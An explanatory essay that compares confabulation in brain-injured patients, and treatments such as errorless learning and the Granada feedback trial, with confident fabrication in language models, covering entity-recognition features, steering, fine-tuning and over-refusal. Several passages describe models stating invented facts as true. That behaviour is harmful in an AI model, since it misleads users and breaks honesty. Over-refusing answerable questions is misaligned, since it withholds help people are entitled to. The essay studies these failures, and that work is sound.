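# Reducing confident fabrication: what the rehabilitation of confabulation suggests for language models

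## Confabulation in patients and confident fabrication in language models

Confabulation is the production of false memories without any intent to deceive. It follows certain brain injuries, and patients who confabulate usually do not doubt what they are saying. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, make an error that looks much the same. When a user asks for a fact that a model did not learn in training, the model sometimes gives a specific false answer as fluently as it would give a true one. Engineers mostly call such errors hallucinations. Fabrication is a narrower term for a specific false answer that a model gives as fact when it lacks the knowledge.

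Some of the treatments clinicians have tried for confabulation closely resemble methods engineers have tried for reducing fabrication in language models. Results with patients might therefore guide work on models, depending on how similar the underlying mechanisms of the two failures are.

### The forms of confabulation and the injuries behind it

Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, burst at the front of her brain. She was convinced that she worked at the clinic. She kept walking out of therapy sessions to see patients she believed were waiting, and she did not change her mind even though none ever were.

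Clinicians often sort confabulations into four forms, following Schnider. Intrusions are wrong items that slip into answers on a memory test, such as a word that was never on the list. Momentary confabulations are false statements made in conversation or in reply to a question, and most are plausible. Fantastic confabulations have no basis in reality. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of believing that the hospital is an art exhibition. In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients act on their false memories and are also amnesic and disoriented. A chatbot's fabricated answer comes closest to a momentary confabulation, because it is a plausible but false reply to a question.

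Patients may also defend what they have said. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with frontal damage who correctly says that he is married with four children, but says he has been married for four months when it has been thirty years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, Henry replies that they are adopted, which is also false. Philosophers and clinicians call the first error primary confabulation and its defence secondary confabulation.

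The usual causes of the behaviourally spontaneous form are a burst aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, head injury and encephalitis (inflammation of the brain). According to Schnider, the location of the damage matters more than its cause. Every recorded patient with this form and a localised lesion had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area on the underside of the frontal lobe, or to regions directly connected with it. The twenty patients studied by Triviño and colleagues fit this pattern less well. All of them acted on their confabulations, but ten had had a stroke in the territory of the right middle cerebral artery, while four had head injuries and three had aneurysms.

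Memory loss alone is not enough to cause confabulation. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, know of no equivalent of confabulation after damage to the hippocampus, which people need to form lasting memories of events.

An old explanation holds that patients fill gaps in memory to avoid embarrassment. Schnider thinks this accounts for some momentary confabulations, but he found no link with the ones that patients act on. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* rejects the idea outright, because patients do not confabulate in response to questions that healthy people would also answer with "I don't know", such as what they did on March 13, 1985. That finding complicates any comparison with language models, because a model can fabricate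 facts about a person who never existed, even though "I don't know" is the only right answer.

### Familiarity and recollection

People can recognise something through recollection, which is the retrieval of particular facts or of the episode itself, or through familiarity, a bare sense of having met the item before. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, retells the psychologist George Mandler's example of the butcher on the bus, in which a passenger is sure that he knows the man but cannot say from where. Yonelinas (2025), in *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe*, ties recollection to the hippocampus and familiarity to regions such as the perirhinal cortex. *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* describes both this division and a rival view, which holds that there is only one kind of memory signal and that people call it familiarity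 when it is weak and recollection when it is strong.

An experiment by Larry Jacoby and two colleagues, which Balota describes, shows how familiarity misleads people when recollection is missing. Volunteers read aloud forty names of people who were not famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Some gave the names their full attention, while others also had to monitor a stream of spoken digits. The experimenters told everyone that none of these people was famous, then asked them to judge which names were famous on a list that mixed old and new names. Attentive readers were less likely to call an old obscure name famous than a new one, because they recollected the earlier list and discounted the familiarity. Distracted readers showed the opposite pattern, because they did not recollect where they had seen the old names and attributed the familiarity to fame.

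Jacoby later worked out a way to put numbers on the two processes. Let R be the probability that a person recollects an item and F the probability that it feels familiar, and assume that the two are independent. If a test asks people to accept anything they have met before, either process will do, and the share they accept is

I = R + F − RF.

If the test tells them to reject items from a particular earlier list, they wrongly accept such an item only when it feels familiar and they do not recollect where it came from:

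E = F(1 − R).

Subtracting gives R = I − E, and F can then be calculated. Suppose people accept 80% of old items on the inclusive test and wrongly accept 30% on the exclusive one. Then R is 0.5 and F is 0.6. Across twenty studies of conditions such as distraction and ageing, R changed by 0.24 on average and F by 0.002. In the example, if R fell by 0.24 to 0.26, wrong acceptances would rise from 30% to 44% even with no change in familiarity. Critics doubt the assumption that R and F are independent, and some experiments have found the two estimates to be correlated.

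E measures the state in which people are prone to invent answers. A person in this state has reason to think an answer exists but has nothing specific to check a guess against, so nothing leads them to reject a plausible one. In the fame experiment, healthy adults formed a false belief from familiarity alone. This falls short of confabulation because they only had to judge fame, and nobody asked them for Weisdorf's biography.

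### Four accounts of what fails

Schnider proposes that patients fail to suppress active memories that have no bearing on the present. In his test, people see a long series of pictures and point out repeats. In the first run, they can rely on familiarity. In the second, the same pictures are used, so everything looks familiar and people must sense which pictures have already appeared in the current run. Healthy people do this easily. Patients who act on their confabulations claim more and more repeats that did not happen, and when they recover on the task they also stop confabulating. Recordings from healthy people show that the filtering happens at 200 to 300 milliseconds, before they recognise what they have retrieved. According to Schnider, however, only a fairly small proportion of patients with momentary confabulations have a faulty filter.

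Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch attribute confabulation to poor monitoring of retrieved memories, at an early stage, a late stage or both. The early stage is the feeling of rightness, a rapid and preconscious sense that a retrieved memory is correct. The late stage is a conscious check of the memory. *Strategic retrieval, confabulations, and delusions* (2009) adds poor control over whether to act on a memory, and argues that confabulation requires several of these deficits together. Schnider concedes that in some patients poor monitoring of a memory's content may contribute alongside a faulty filter.

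According to the source-monitoring account, patients retrieve real material from memory but mistake its origin, so they may believe that an event from another decade, or something they only imagined, happened last week. One part of source monitoring, called reality monitoring, is judging whether a remembered item was perceived or produced by oneself. *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring* notes that confabulating patients have difficulty with reality-monitoring tasks and sometimes take imagined events for real ones. Schnider objects that the standard tests of source memory, which demand conscious effort, have failed to separate patients who confabulate from those who do not.

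Elisa Ciaramelli and her colleagues propose that patients process too much irrelevant information, which inflates the feeling of rightness. Ciaramelli, Ghetti and colleagues (2006), in *When true memory availability promotes false memory*, found that confabulating patients, unlike other amnesic patients, described both true and false memories in terms of irrelevant information related to the test items. Ciaramelli and Ghetti (2007), in *What are confabulators' memories made of?*, suggest that a failure to inhibit these irrelevant memories may produce the patients' sense of remembering. The late checks may then be intact but go unused, because the memory already seems beyond question to the patient.

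### How a language model comes to fabricate

A language model is a network that takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Training on a very large body of text sets the network's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Any fact the model can produce unaided is somehow stored in these weights, but the model has no episodes to recollect.

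The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds to it. This vector is called the residual stream, and the values inside the network as it processes a given text are its internal activations. When a question contains a name, early layers combine the parts of the name in the vector at the name's last token. In later layers, components called attention heads carry facts about the person from there to the position where the answer begins.

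The separate numbers in such a vector are hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder or SAE, to rewrite the vector x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that direction on the current text, and b is a constant. Training penalises poor reconstruction and every strength above zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Each direction in this dictionary is called a feature, or latent, and many features correspond to something a person can name.

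Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied SAEs to Gemma 2, a family of open Google models that are small by 2026 standards. They found known-entity features, active mostly on names the model could recall facts about, and unknown-entity features, active mostly on names it could not. For example, the name LeBron James activates the leading known-entity feature, while Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, activates the leading unknown-entity feature. This familiarity signal is the closest thing in a model to the passenger's sense that he knows the butcher, though similar behaviour does not establish that it plays the same role.

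Steering tests what a feature does. The researcher picks a direction d and adds some multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd.

The chat version of Gemma 2 declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown. When Ferrando and colleagues added the known-entity direction, the model made up an answer. Such an answer might read "Wilson Brown was born on June 2, 1988, in Dayton, Ohio" (an illustration, not a quotation). A reader who had not heard of Brown would have no reason to doubt it. Models also fabricate without steering, so the problem matters outside the laboratory.

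Steering lasts only as long as the researcher applies it. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a base model, which continues a text, into a chat model that answers questions. Google's examples for Gemma 2 included some that encouraged the model to decline to answer. Retrieval uses a search program to find documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, with an instruction to answer from them. It does not change the weights or directly alter the activations.

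### Correct answers, fabrications and abstentions

A patient or a model can answer a question correctly, answer it falsely, or abstain, which means giving no substantive answer because the knowledge is missing. A remedy can shift responses among all three outcomes, so a fall in fabrications alone is not enough to judge it by. The hypothetical figures below show two remedies applied to the same model, each tested on 100 questions.

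| | Correct | Fabricated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Remedy A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Remedy B | 15 | 10 | 75 |

Both remedies remove three quarters of the fabrications. Remedy A does so without losing any correct answers, while remedy B loses 25, a loss known as over-refusal. Coverage, the share of questions that receive a substantive answer, falls from 80% to 50% under A and to 25% under B. A model could avoid all fabrication by abstaining from every question, but it would then be useless.

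Caution can hide a patient's confusion in the same way. One of Schnider's patients was so wary during the second run of pictures that he denied seeing any repeats, which meant he made no false claims. His confusion showed only when the testers repeated the task and told him that correct recognitions would count too. Triviño and colleagues avoided this problem in their treatment trial by scoring confabulations, correct responses and non-responses separately.

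The counts also have weaknesses. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulated memory can happen to be accurate, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model may correctly guess a fact about someone it does not recognise. Some correct answers therefore come from the process that a remedy is meant to stop, and losing them does little harm.

### Where to intervene

The proposed treatments differ on where the trouble starts. One is to prevent errors during learning, on the view that giving a wrong answer makes it more likely next time. Another is to let the error happen and then correct it with conclusive proof. A third is to cue the patient or model to check before answering, which assumes that the ability to check survives but goes unused, as Ciaramelli's account suggests it may in patients. If the early signal itself is at fault, it makes more sense to adjust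 that signal, which engineers can do directly in models by steering. The last proposal is to have an outside record supply the evidence for facts that patients and models cannot reliably recall. A model would need such a record to give the birth date of a real but obscure player, because even a perfectly accurate sense of familiarity could only keep it from guessing.

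## Preventing errors during learning

One way to stop a learner from giving wrong answers is to prevent mistakes during teaching. Therapists call this errorless learning and have used it since the 1990s with people whose memory is badly impaired. Developers cannot control a language model's guesses this way, but they do choose which facts to train it on, and some choices make fabrication worse.

### How errorless learning works

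Page, Wilson and colleagues, in *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*, taught memory-impaired people lists of twelve five-letter words in two ways. In the errorful condition, the experimenter gave the first two letters, such as WA, and asked the patient to guess the word. After three guesses, the patient heard the right word and wrote it down. If a patient guessed correctly straight away, the experimenter switched to a different target so that learning still began with a mistake. In the errorless condition, the experimenter gave the first two letters and the answer together, such as BL and BLIND, and the patient wrote the word down at once. Patients went through each list three times and did both conditions about a week apart.

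Therapists use the same principle for practical tasks. *A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training* (Bertens, Fasotti and colleagues, 2013) describes a version in which the therapist divides a task, such as processing the mail, into steps, demonstrates them and supplies cue cards. The therapist withdraws the cues only once the patient can do the steps without hesitation or error. *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) reports a suggestion that the method should be called "error-reducing" because patients still make some mistakes.

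Learners can take an active part in errorless learning. Lubinsky, Rich and Anderson (2009), in *Errorless learning and elaborative self-generation*, had some people work out the answer from clues that made it almost obvious, such as the letters BAN, then "peel", then "fruit" for "banana". This increased the benefit of errorless learning when the later test supplied a cue, but not when people had to recall the words freely.

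### Why a wrong guess sticks

The case for errorless learning rests on a distinction between explicit memory, which involves consciously recollecting an experience, and implicit memory, in which the experience affects behaviour without recollection. In *When implicit learning fails*, Baddeley and Wilson (1994) proposed that a major function of explicit memory is to eliminate errors. A healthy person who guesses WATER when the answer is WAGON will usually remember that WATER was wrong. An amnesic patient does not remember the correction, but saying WATER still makes the word come to mind more easily next time. Bertens and colleagues describe the same process in terms of neurons, with connections between cells that fire together growing stronger whether the response is right or wrong.

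Baddeley and Wilson tested the idea on people with amnesia, healthy older adults and healthy young adults. Participants saw the first letters of words that had many possible endings, and either guessed or received the answer immediately. The researchers then tested them over nine trials. All three groups did better without guessing, and the amnesic group gained most. According to Page and colleagues, all 16 amnesic participants learned better when the experimenters prevented mistakes.

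In their first experiment, Page and colleagues asked patients for the first word that came to mind. Nine severely impaired patients produced an average of 0.8 of six target words after errorful learning and 2.2 after errorless learning. Fourteen moderately impaired patients averaged 1.1 and 2.9, respectively. These are large relative gains, but the severely impaired patients still missed nearly two thirds of the words after errorless learning.

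In a second experiment, patients saw a series of words and had to say which ones they had written down earlier. Some of the words were wrong guesses they had made but never written down.

| Type of word | Accepted by severely impaired patients | Accepted by moderately impaired patients |
|---|---|---|
| Words they had written down | 78% | 89% |
| Their own wrong guesses | 50% | 76% |
| Another patient's wrong guesses | 26% | 37% |
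| Unrelated new words | 9% | 11% |

The figures for another patient's guesses come from the errorless session, and the rest come from the errorful one. Those guesses began with the same letters as the targets, which probably explains why patients accepted them more often than unrelated words. The rate roughly doubled again when patients had made the guess themselves. On a separate test, the severely impaired patients could not reliably say which of two tasks a word had come from. They were right 46 times out of 77, compared with 112 out of 123 for healthy people. Like Jacoby's distracted readers, they found words familiar but lacked the recollection needed to discount that familiarity.

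Some researchers dispute the role of implicit memory. In 1998, Hunkin and colleagues found an errorless advantage when patients tried to recall the words, but none on a test of implicit memory, and they attributed the advantage to the patients' remaining explicit memory. Page and colleagues argue that the implicit test could not have detected interference from earlier errors. For example, patients who had guessed ARCHES and ARROWS when the word was ARTIST later had to complete a pattern that only ARTIST would fit, so they could not repeat their wrong guesses. Page and colleagues also question whether the explicit-memory explanation is coherent, because detailed explicit memory would let patients reject their old errors, and explicit memory too vague for that would behave just like implicit memory. Lubinsky and colleagues found more direct evidence when they asked people with mild cognitive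 impairment to complete word beginnings with whatever came to mind. The participants produced their own earlier errors more often than would be expected by chance.

### Evidence from amnesia and skill learning

The evidence for errorless learning comes from studies of amnesia and skill learning, and does not establish that the method reduces confabulation. Wilson, Baddeley and colleagues (1994) tested it on word lists and in five single-case studies of people with severe memory impairment. Other trials have taught patients names, faces and household tasks.

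Korsakoff's syndrome is a memory disorder that follows thiamine deficiency and usually heavy drinking. Many people with it confabulate, so it would be an obvious place to look for an effect of errorless learning on confabulation. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (2015) counted four studies, of mixed quality, of errorless learning in these patients. In one, a patient learned to enter information into an electronic memory aid; in another, eight patients learned invented pairs of faces and names. *The Use of an Errorless Learning Application to Support Re-Learning* (2022) likewise describes memory rehabilitation for the syndrome as focused mainly on skills.

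Brooks (2022), in *Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services*, found thirteen studies of psychosocial treatments for confabulation. Diaries, prompts and direct feedback on errors recur among the methods. A 2019 study by Rensen and colleagues, which compared a treatment group and a control group of nursing-home residents with Korsakoff's syndrome, may be an exception.

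Errorless learning may also have limited benefit because it controls how a patient takes in new material, whereas many confabulations draw on old memories. A therapist could have used it to teach Schnider's retired psychiatrist the name of his ward, but his belief that he worked at the clinic did not come from mistakes made while learning. The method seems better suited to momentary confabulations, since a false reply to a question resembles a guess. Baddeley and Wilson's theory predicts, though this is not a finding, that giving a false reply once makes it more likely the next time. If so, staff would do well not to quiz patients about things they cannot recall.

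### Learning from errors

When therapists prevent every mistake, they also take over noticing mistakes from the patient. Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues (2013) argue in *Comparison of error-based and errorless learning* that this is why skills taught without errors tend not to carry over to new tasks, where the patient needs the same close support again. Their alternative, error-based learning, lets patients make mistakes under supervision and trains them to notice and correct the mistakes themselves.

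*Do People With Severe Traumatic Brain Injury Benefit From Making Errors?* (Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues, 2017) reports the trial that followed, which randomly assigned 54 adults to error-based or errorless learning. Each had eight weekly sessions at home, four spent learning to cook a stir-fry and four on tasks related to personal goals. In the error-based group, therapists began by making deliberate mistakes for participants to spot. Participants then predicted where they might go wrong and practised stopping to check. When a participant made a mistake, the therapist waited up to ten seconds, then asked a general question about where they were up to, and gave a specific prompt only if that failed. In the errorless group, therapists modelled each action and stepped in before a mistake could happen.

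For the main test, participants baked a chocolate cake and made an omelette by themselves. After adjustment for starting scores and education, the error-based group made an average of 36.25 errors and the errorless group 42.57. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1 to about 12 errors. The error-based group also gained a more accurate view of their own abilities, as judged against their carers' ratings. The groups did not differ on a route-planning test unlike anything in the training, or in self-awareness or daily functioning six months later.

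This evidence is modest. The researchers had calculated that they needed 123 participants, and error-based learning differed from errorless learning in several ways. For example, it gave people more practice at retrieving the steps from memory, which may help regardless of errors. However, participants' depression, anxiety and stress fell during errorless learning and did not fall reliably in the other group.

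The trial does not contradict Baddeley and Wilson, who studied people with amnesia and tested whether they remembered what they had learned. Ownsworth and colleagues selected people with poor planning and self-control and tested whether they could manage a related task. Error-based learning also differs from guessing and then hearing the answer. Mistakes help people who can remember what they did wrong, or who can at least acquire a habit of checking.

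Work on healthy older adults fits this reading. Montoro-Membila, Maraver and colleagues (2025), in *How do older adults correct memory errors?*, induced false memories with sentences that implied something without stating it. They then gave participants the correct answer, sometimes with a further question that prompted them to revise their response. Younger and older adults both made fewer errors afterwards. Older adults gained most from repeated practice with feedback, and their improvement carried over to new material. They did not have amnesia, so they could probably use a correction that one of Baddeley and Wilson's patients would have forgotten.

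### Why a model's wrong guesses do not strengthen themselves

Ordinary fine-tuning is already errorless in the therapist's sense. Developers supply a question with its answer, and the model never has to act on a guess. If p is the probability that the model gives a token, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

L = −log p(correct token).

The model calculates these probabilities from a raw score for each token. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the correct token and p for every other token, where p is the token's probability. Training moves the scores against the slope, so it pushes the correct token's score up and all the others down, and it pushes the most likely wrong token down the most. Suppose a model completing a sentence about a player's birthplace gives Dayton a probability of 0.6 and Tulsa 0.1, treating each city as one token. If the training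 text has Tulsa, the push on Tulsa's score is +0.9 and the push on Dayton's is −0.6, before multiplying by the size of the training step.

The opposite happens in amnesic patients, whose habitual wrong answers become stronger with repetition. A model's weights stay the same while it answers users, so a fabrication in one conversation does not by itself make fabrication more likely in the next. The main clinical argument for preventing errors does not apply to ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is different because the model trains on its own graded answers, so rewarding a plausible fabrication will strengthen it.

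### How new facts can cause fabrication

Fine-tuning can increase fabrication even when every training answer is true. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that this happens when the facts are new to the model. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from a research fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, reports the same problem in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and offers an explanation.

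Training a model on a fact that its weights do not already encode can teach it that fact, but it can also teach it a general tendency to state things that its weights do not support. Before training, the model has no more basis for a true statement about last month's election than for an invented one, so learning to produce the true statement may also make it more likely to produce inventions. This risk depends on how well the training answers match what the model has already learned, and checking the answers for accuracy will not reveal a mismatch.

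The direct remedy is to leave unfamiliar facts out of the fine-tuning data. A developer can put each question to the model several times before fine-tuning and keep only those it tends to answer correctly. This removes one source of fabrication, but the model learns no new facts. It also sees only questions it can answer, so the examples don't show where its knowledge ends. Patients in errorless learning face a similar limitation, since they practise correct responses and get little practice at noticing when they are about to go wrong. The comparison between patients and models is stronger for this drawback than for the reason to prevent errors. To learn when not to answer, a model needs some examples in which the right response is "I don't know".

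### Preventative steering

Preventative steering is meant to teach a model new facts without making it more likely to fabricate in general. Researchers first find a direction in the model's activations associated with fabrication, by comparing its average activations when it fabricates and when it does not. They add this direction to the activations throughout fine-tuning and remove it when training ends. Because the added direction already makes the model more likely to make unsupported claims, training is less likely to build that tendency into the weights. The more obvious alternative is to fine-tune as usual and then steer the model away from fabrication whenever it runs.

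*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* compared preventative steering with steering after training on 1,000 facts more recent than the model's training data, each rephrased as 20 short question-and-answer conversations. Another language model graded 200 answers to a separate set of 20 questions for hallucination, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before fine-tuning, the model got about 6% of the new facts right, because it could infer a few from older information. After ordinary fine-tuning, it got 93% right. When steering was strong enough to return the hallucination score to its baseline of about 20, accuracy on the new facts was 37% with steering after training and 79% with preventative steering.

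With preventative steering, the model therefore got about 140 fewer of the 1,000 facts right, compared with 560 fewer under the alternative. The accuracy figure does not separate false answers from abstentions, so some of those 140 may have become new fabrications. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, held steady under preventative steering and fell under the alternative. But MMLU is multiple-choice, so it gives little indication of whether a model has started declining open questions it could have answered.

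Fine-tuning the model on sound medical data did not make it fabricate more, but preventative steering during that training lowered its hallucination score from its baseline to nearly zero. The same gap leaves it unclear whether this drop is a real improvement or a sign of over-refusal.

Preventative steering is an odd counterpart to errorless learning because it pushes the model towards guessing throughout training, while a therapist tries to keep the patient from guessing. It depends on removing that push cleanly afterwards, which a therapist cannot do with a patient.

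## Correcting patients' errors with certain feedback

Some clinicians treat confabulation by allowing or even provoking false answers and then proving to the patient that each one is wrong. This is the opposite of errorless learning, which is meant to prevent mistakes. The best evidence for correcting errors this way is a small trial in Granada, Spain, by Triviño and colleagues. After three weeks of treatment, their patients confabulated much less and gave about twice as many correct answers.

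Other evidence is limited. Francis, MacCallum and Pierce (2022), in *Interventions for confabulation*, found 11 studies covering 10 types of intervention. Most of the interventions reduced or ended the patients' confabulations, but most of the studies were of poor quality. Brooks's overlapping review included 13 studies, 10 of which were case studies. A case study cannot show what would have happened without treatment, and some patients improve within nine months anyway. Clinicians are also more likely to write up a patient who got better.

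### Early cases of confrontation

In 2002, Del Grosso Destreri and colleagues described a 53-year-old woman who confabulated after encephalitis damaged her frontal and temporal lobes. She kept a diary, and the clinicians confronted her with the differences between the confabulations in it and what had really happened. They thought her main problem was that she was unaware of her deficits. Triviño and colleagues report that the treatment took 76 sessions over three months, while Brooks reports two sessions a day for a month in hospital, then two days a week for another month. Afterwards, the woman confabulated less, had more insight into her condition and coped better with everyday tasks.

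It is hard to tell how much the diary contributed. The woman also had a strict routine, a calendar and timer, map exercises and counselling, and the clinicians trained her family. Treatment began only four months after her illness, so she might have improved without it.

In 1999, Mattioli and colleagues reported a longer effort with a man who was still confabulating a year after a head injury. Once a week for two years, a therapist recorded a conversation with him about events in his life, using photographs and letters as evidence. The therapist then played the recording back and went through his statements with him. He became aware of his memory problem and confabulated less overall, though his confabulations about specific episodes from his own past did not decrease. On tests of verbal memory, his remaining confabulations became more plausible. DeLuca saw a similar change in one of two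 patients he described in 1992, whose elaborate stories gave way to short, believable statements. This change has a drawback, because families and staff will find believable confabulations harder to spot.

Triviño and colleagues built on the diary case and on another in which a patient learned to press a clicker when he noticed himself swearing. They concluded that feedback should be systematic and leave the patient in no doubt. They also wanted a treatment that more hospitals could use. Many patients are discharged before they could complete months of sessions, and a diary is of little use to someone who cannot write, sees poorly or does not believe anything is wrong.

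### How the Granada trial worked

Triviño and colleagues recruited 20 patients at San Rafael University Hospital between April 2013 and April 2015. According to relatives or doctors, all had confabulated for at least three months without improving. Patients also had to give false answers in a 60-question interview, because the treatment relied on provoking confabulations that a therapist could correct. The researchers excluded people with dementia, a history of psychiatric illness, or a history of alcohol or drug abuse. The last exclusion rules out most people with Korsakoff's syndrome.

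Ten patients started treatment straight away, and the other ten waited three weeks. Patients had nine sessions, three a week, with 12 items to learn in each. Three sessions used words and pictures, such as a picture of a guitar. Three used news stories and celebrities. The other three used personal material, such as a photograph of the patient at a wedding or a sentence about the therapist going swimming. Half of the items came from the therapist and half from the patient, who might read out a word or imagine an animal. The personal sessions had no imagined items, because the therapist would have struggled to check them against reality.

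The therapist asked patients to recall the items immediately and again after ten minutes. If they could not recall an item, she gave a cue, such as the category it belonged to. Patients then had to say whether they had seen, heard or imagined each item, and whether it had come from the therapist or from themselves. These questions exercise reality monitoring, since a patient has to tell an animal they imagined from one they saw in a picture.

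After each round of recall, the therapist went through the patient's correct answers, non-responses and errors. For every error, she showed the original item again, and she never gave the patient the benefit of the doubt. If a patient recalled a piano when the item was a guitar, for example, she would show the picture of the guitar. This was meant to make the correction impossible to dispute. Patients did not get another chance to study the items. The therapist also told them to pay more attention to the material and to think before answering, adding, "If you do not remember, not answering is better than guessing."

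To measure the effect, the researchers held three similar sessions without feedback before treatment and three after it, using material that did not appear in the treatment. Patients were asked to recall 12 items twice in each session, so they could give at most 72 correct responses over three sessions. Confabulations had no upper limit, because a patient could invent any number of items. They included guesses, confusions about time or place, mixtures of two or more items, and bizarre inventions.

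### More correct answers without more silence

The table gives the average scores before and after the three weeks.

| | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting: before | Waiting: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct responses | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| Non-responses | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Correct source judgements | 26.1 | 38.0 | 25.0 | 26.7 |
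| Source errors | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

The treated patients improved by answering more accurately, not by answering less often, even though the therapist had told them that silence was better than guessing. Their non-responses fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Counting both correct responses and confabulations, they gave about 52 answers before treatment and 51 afterwards, and the share that were correct doubled from 42% to 84%. The waiting patients went from about 51 answers to 58, while their correct share slipped from 41% to 38%.

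The treated patients' result is better than that of the hypothetical remedy A described earlier, which left a language model's correct answers unchanged. The patients could do better because they had studied each item minutes before and could often recall the right answer. A language model has no such memory to draw on when someone asks it about a player who never appeared in its training data.

The gain in correct responses also depended on whether the therapist gave cues. It was clear with cues but fell just short of statistical significance when patients recalled items unaided. Confabulations decreased both with and without cues, and for every type of material.

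Five of the waiting patients left hospital early, and the other five completed the treatment. These five confabulated less and gave more correct responses only after treatment. They finished with averages of 11.0 confabulations, 39.2 correct responses and 22.6 non-responses, close to the scores of the group treated immediately. This repeated result strengthens the case that the treatment caused the improvement, though five people is a very small group.

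Triviño and colleagues suggest that the waiting patients got worse because leaving people to confabulate encourages more confabulation. Baddeley and Wilson's theory that amnesic patients tend to repeat their own errors could explain this. The waiting patients took the same three test sessions twice without hearing which answers were wrong, so some may have repeated answers they had invented in the first round. They may also have become more comfortable with the test and more willing to guess.

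### Changes in daily life and in memory

The improvement carried over into daily life. Before treatment, all but one of the 20 patients acted on their confabulations every day. For instance, those who could walk tried to leave for work, and some who were paralysed on one side tried to get up and do housework. The ten waiting patients were still acting on their confabulations daily after three weeks. Of the 15 patients who completed treatment, 13 no longer acted on their confabulations and two acted on them once a week at most. Relatives also reported fewer arguments and less need for supervision.

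All 20 patients also had Fregoli syndrome, which Triviño and colleagues define as finding unknown faces excessively familiar. Only four of the 15 treated patients still had symptoms of it after treatment. The faces may have stopped seeming familiar, or patients may have learned not to trust the feeling. The reports don't show which happened, because they came from relatives and therapists who observed the patients' behaviour.

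The patients' memories remained poor. On a standard test with a list of 16 words, the 15 treated patients recalled an average of 1.9 words after a long delay when tested before treatment, and 2.1 when tested afterwards. Asked to pick out the listed words from a larger set, they recognised about 13 both times. However, the number of words they wrongly claimed to recognise fell from 12.5 to 7.4. They had become better at rejecting false memories, although their retrieval of true ones had not improved. Their confabulations in the 60-question interview also fell, from 17.4 to 7.4. These results are weaker evidence than the main scores because the waiting patients did not repeat these tests before starting treatment, so there is no untreated group for comparison.

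According to Baddeley and Wilson, people who can recall only two words out of 16 should do badly when a therapist lets them make mistakes. The Granada patients' improvement is compatible with this if they were learning a habit. The tests used different material from the treatment, so the patients did not need to remember any correction. They needed to look more carefully and hesitate before answering, and people with amnesia can often acquire habits without remembering the lessons. Triviño and colleagues argue that three weeks was too short to rebuild a damaged ability, and infer that the patients could already check their memories but had not been doing so. After treatment, the patients were more aware of their memory problems and expressed little certainty about the few confabulations they still produced.

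### Why arguing with relatives does not help

Families often contradict confabulating patients, usually without success. The patients in the trial had often argued with others over their false beliefs for months, and it had not helped them. According to Triviño and colleagues, occasional or inconsistent correction may even make confabulation worse.

They suggest several reasons. Relatives rarely have conclusive proof to hand, and a confabulation may contain some truth. Patients also defend false claims with further false claims, as Henry did when he said his four children were adopted. They may trust a therapist's medical authority more than a relative's word.

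In ordinary life, patients can also explain away evidence that they are wrong. Schnider's retired psychiatrist never found any patients waiting for him, but an empty waiting room does not prove that nobody had an appointment. A daughter who tells her father that he retired years ago is asking him to take her word over a vivid memory. The Granada therapist avoided this difficulty by using material she could check. When a patient made a mistake, she could present the original item again, minutes after the patient had first seen or heard it.

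These explanations are plausible but untested. The trial did not compare therapists with relatives, or conclusive feedback with vague feedback. If conclusive proof is essential, therapists will struggle to apply the method directly to many of the false beliefs that trouble families most, because nobody recorded the events in question. The improvement in daily life is therefore encouraging, as it suggests that practising on unrelated topics, such as guitars and celebrities, can still help patients elsewhere.

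### Clinicians who avoid confrontation

Not everyone agrees with confronting patients about their errors. In a 2008 case that Brooks reviewed, Fotopoulou encouraged the people around a 19-year-old man with frontal damage to be curious about his confabulations and cautious about contradicting him. He became less distressed and agitated. He also learned to monitor himself and talked less about his violent confabulations, which made him less aggressive.

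The 2019 study of Korsakoff's syndrome by Rensen and colleagues poses a bigger challenge to the case for confrontation. Their errorless approach avoided confrontation and questions where possible and gave residents correct information instead. Brooks reports that false answers to questions became less common in the treatment group but not in the control group. Spontaneous confabulations, which patients produce without being asked anything, did not change in either group. Brooks gave this study and the Granada trial similar quality scores of 0.77 and 0.71 out of 1.

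Two nearly opposite methods therefore both seem to reduce false answers. In both, staff consistently supplied the right information, either before an error or straight after it. That consistency may matter more than whether patients make mistakes. But the studies involved different kinds of patients, and only Triviño and colleagues found an improvement in the confabulations that patients acted on.

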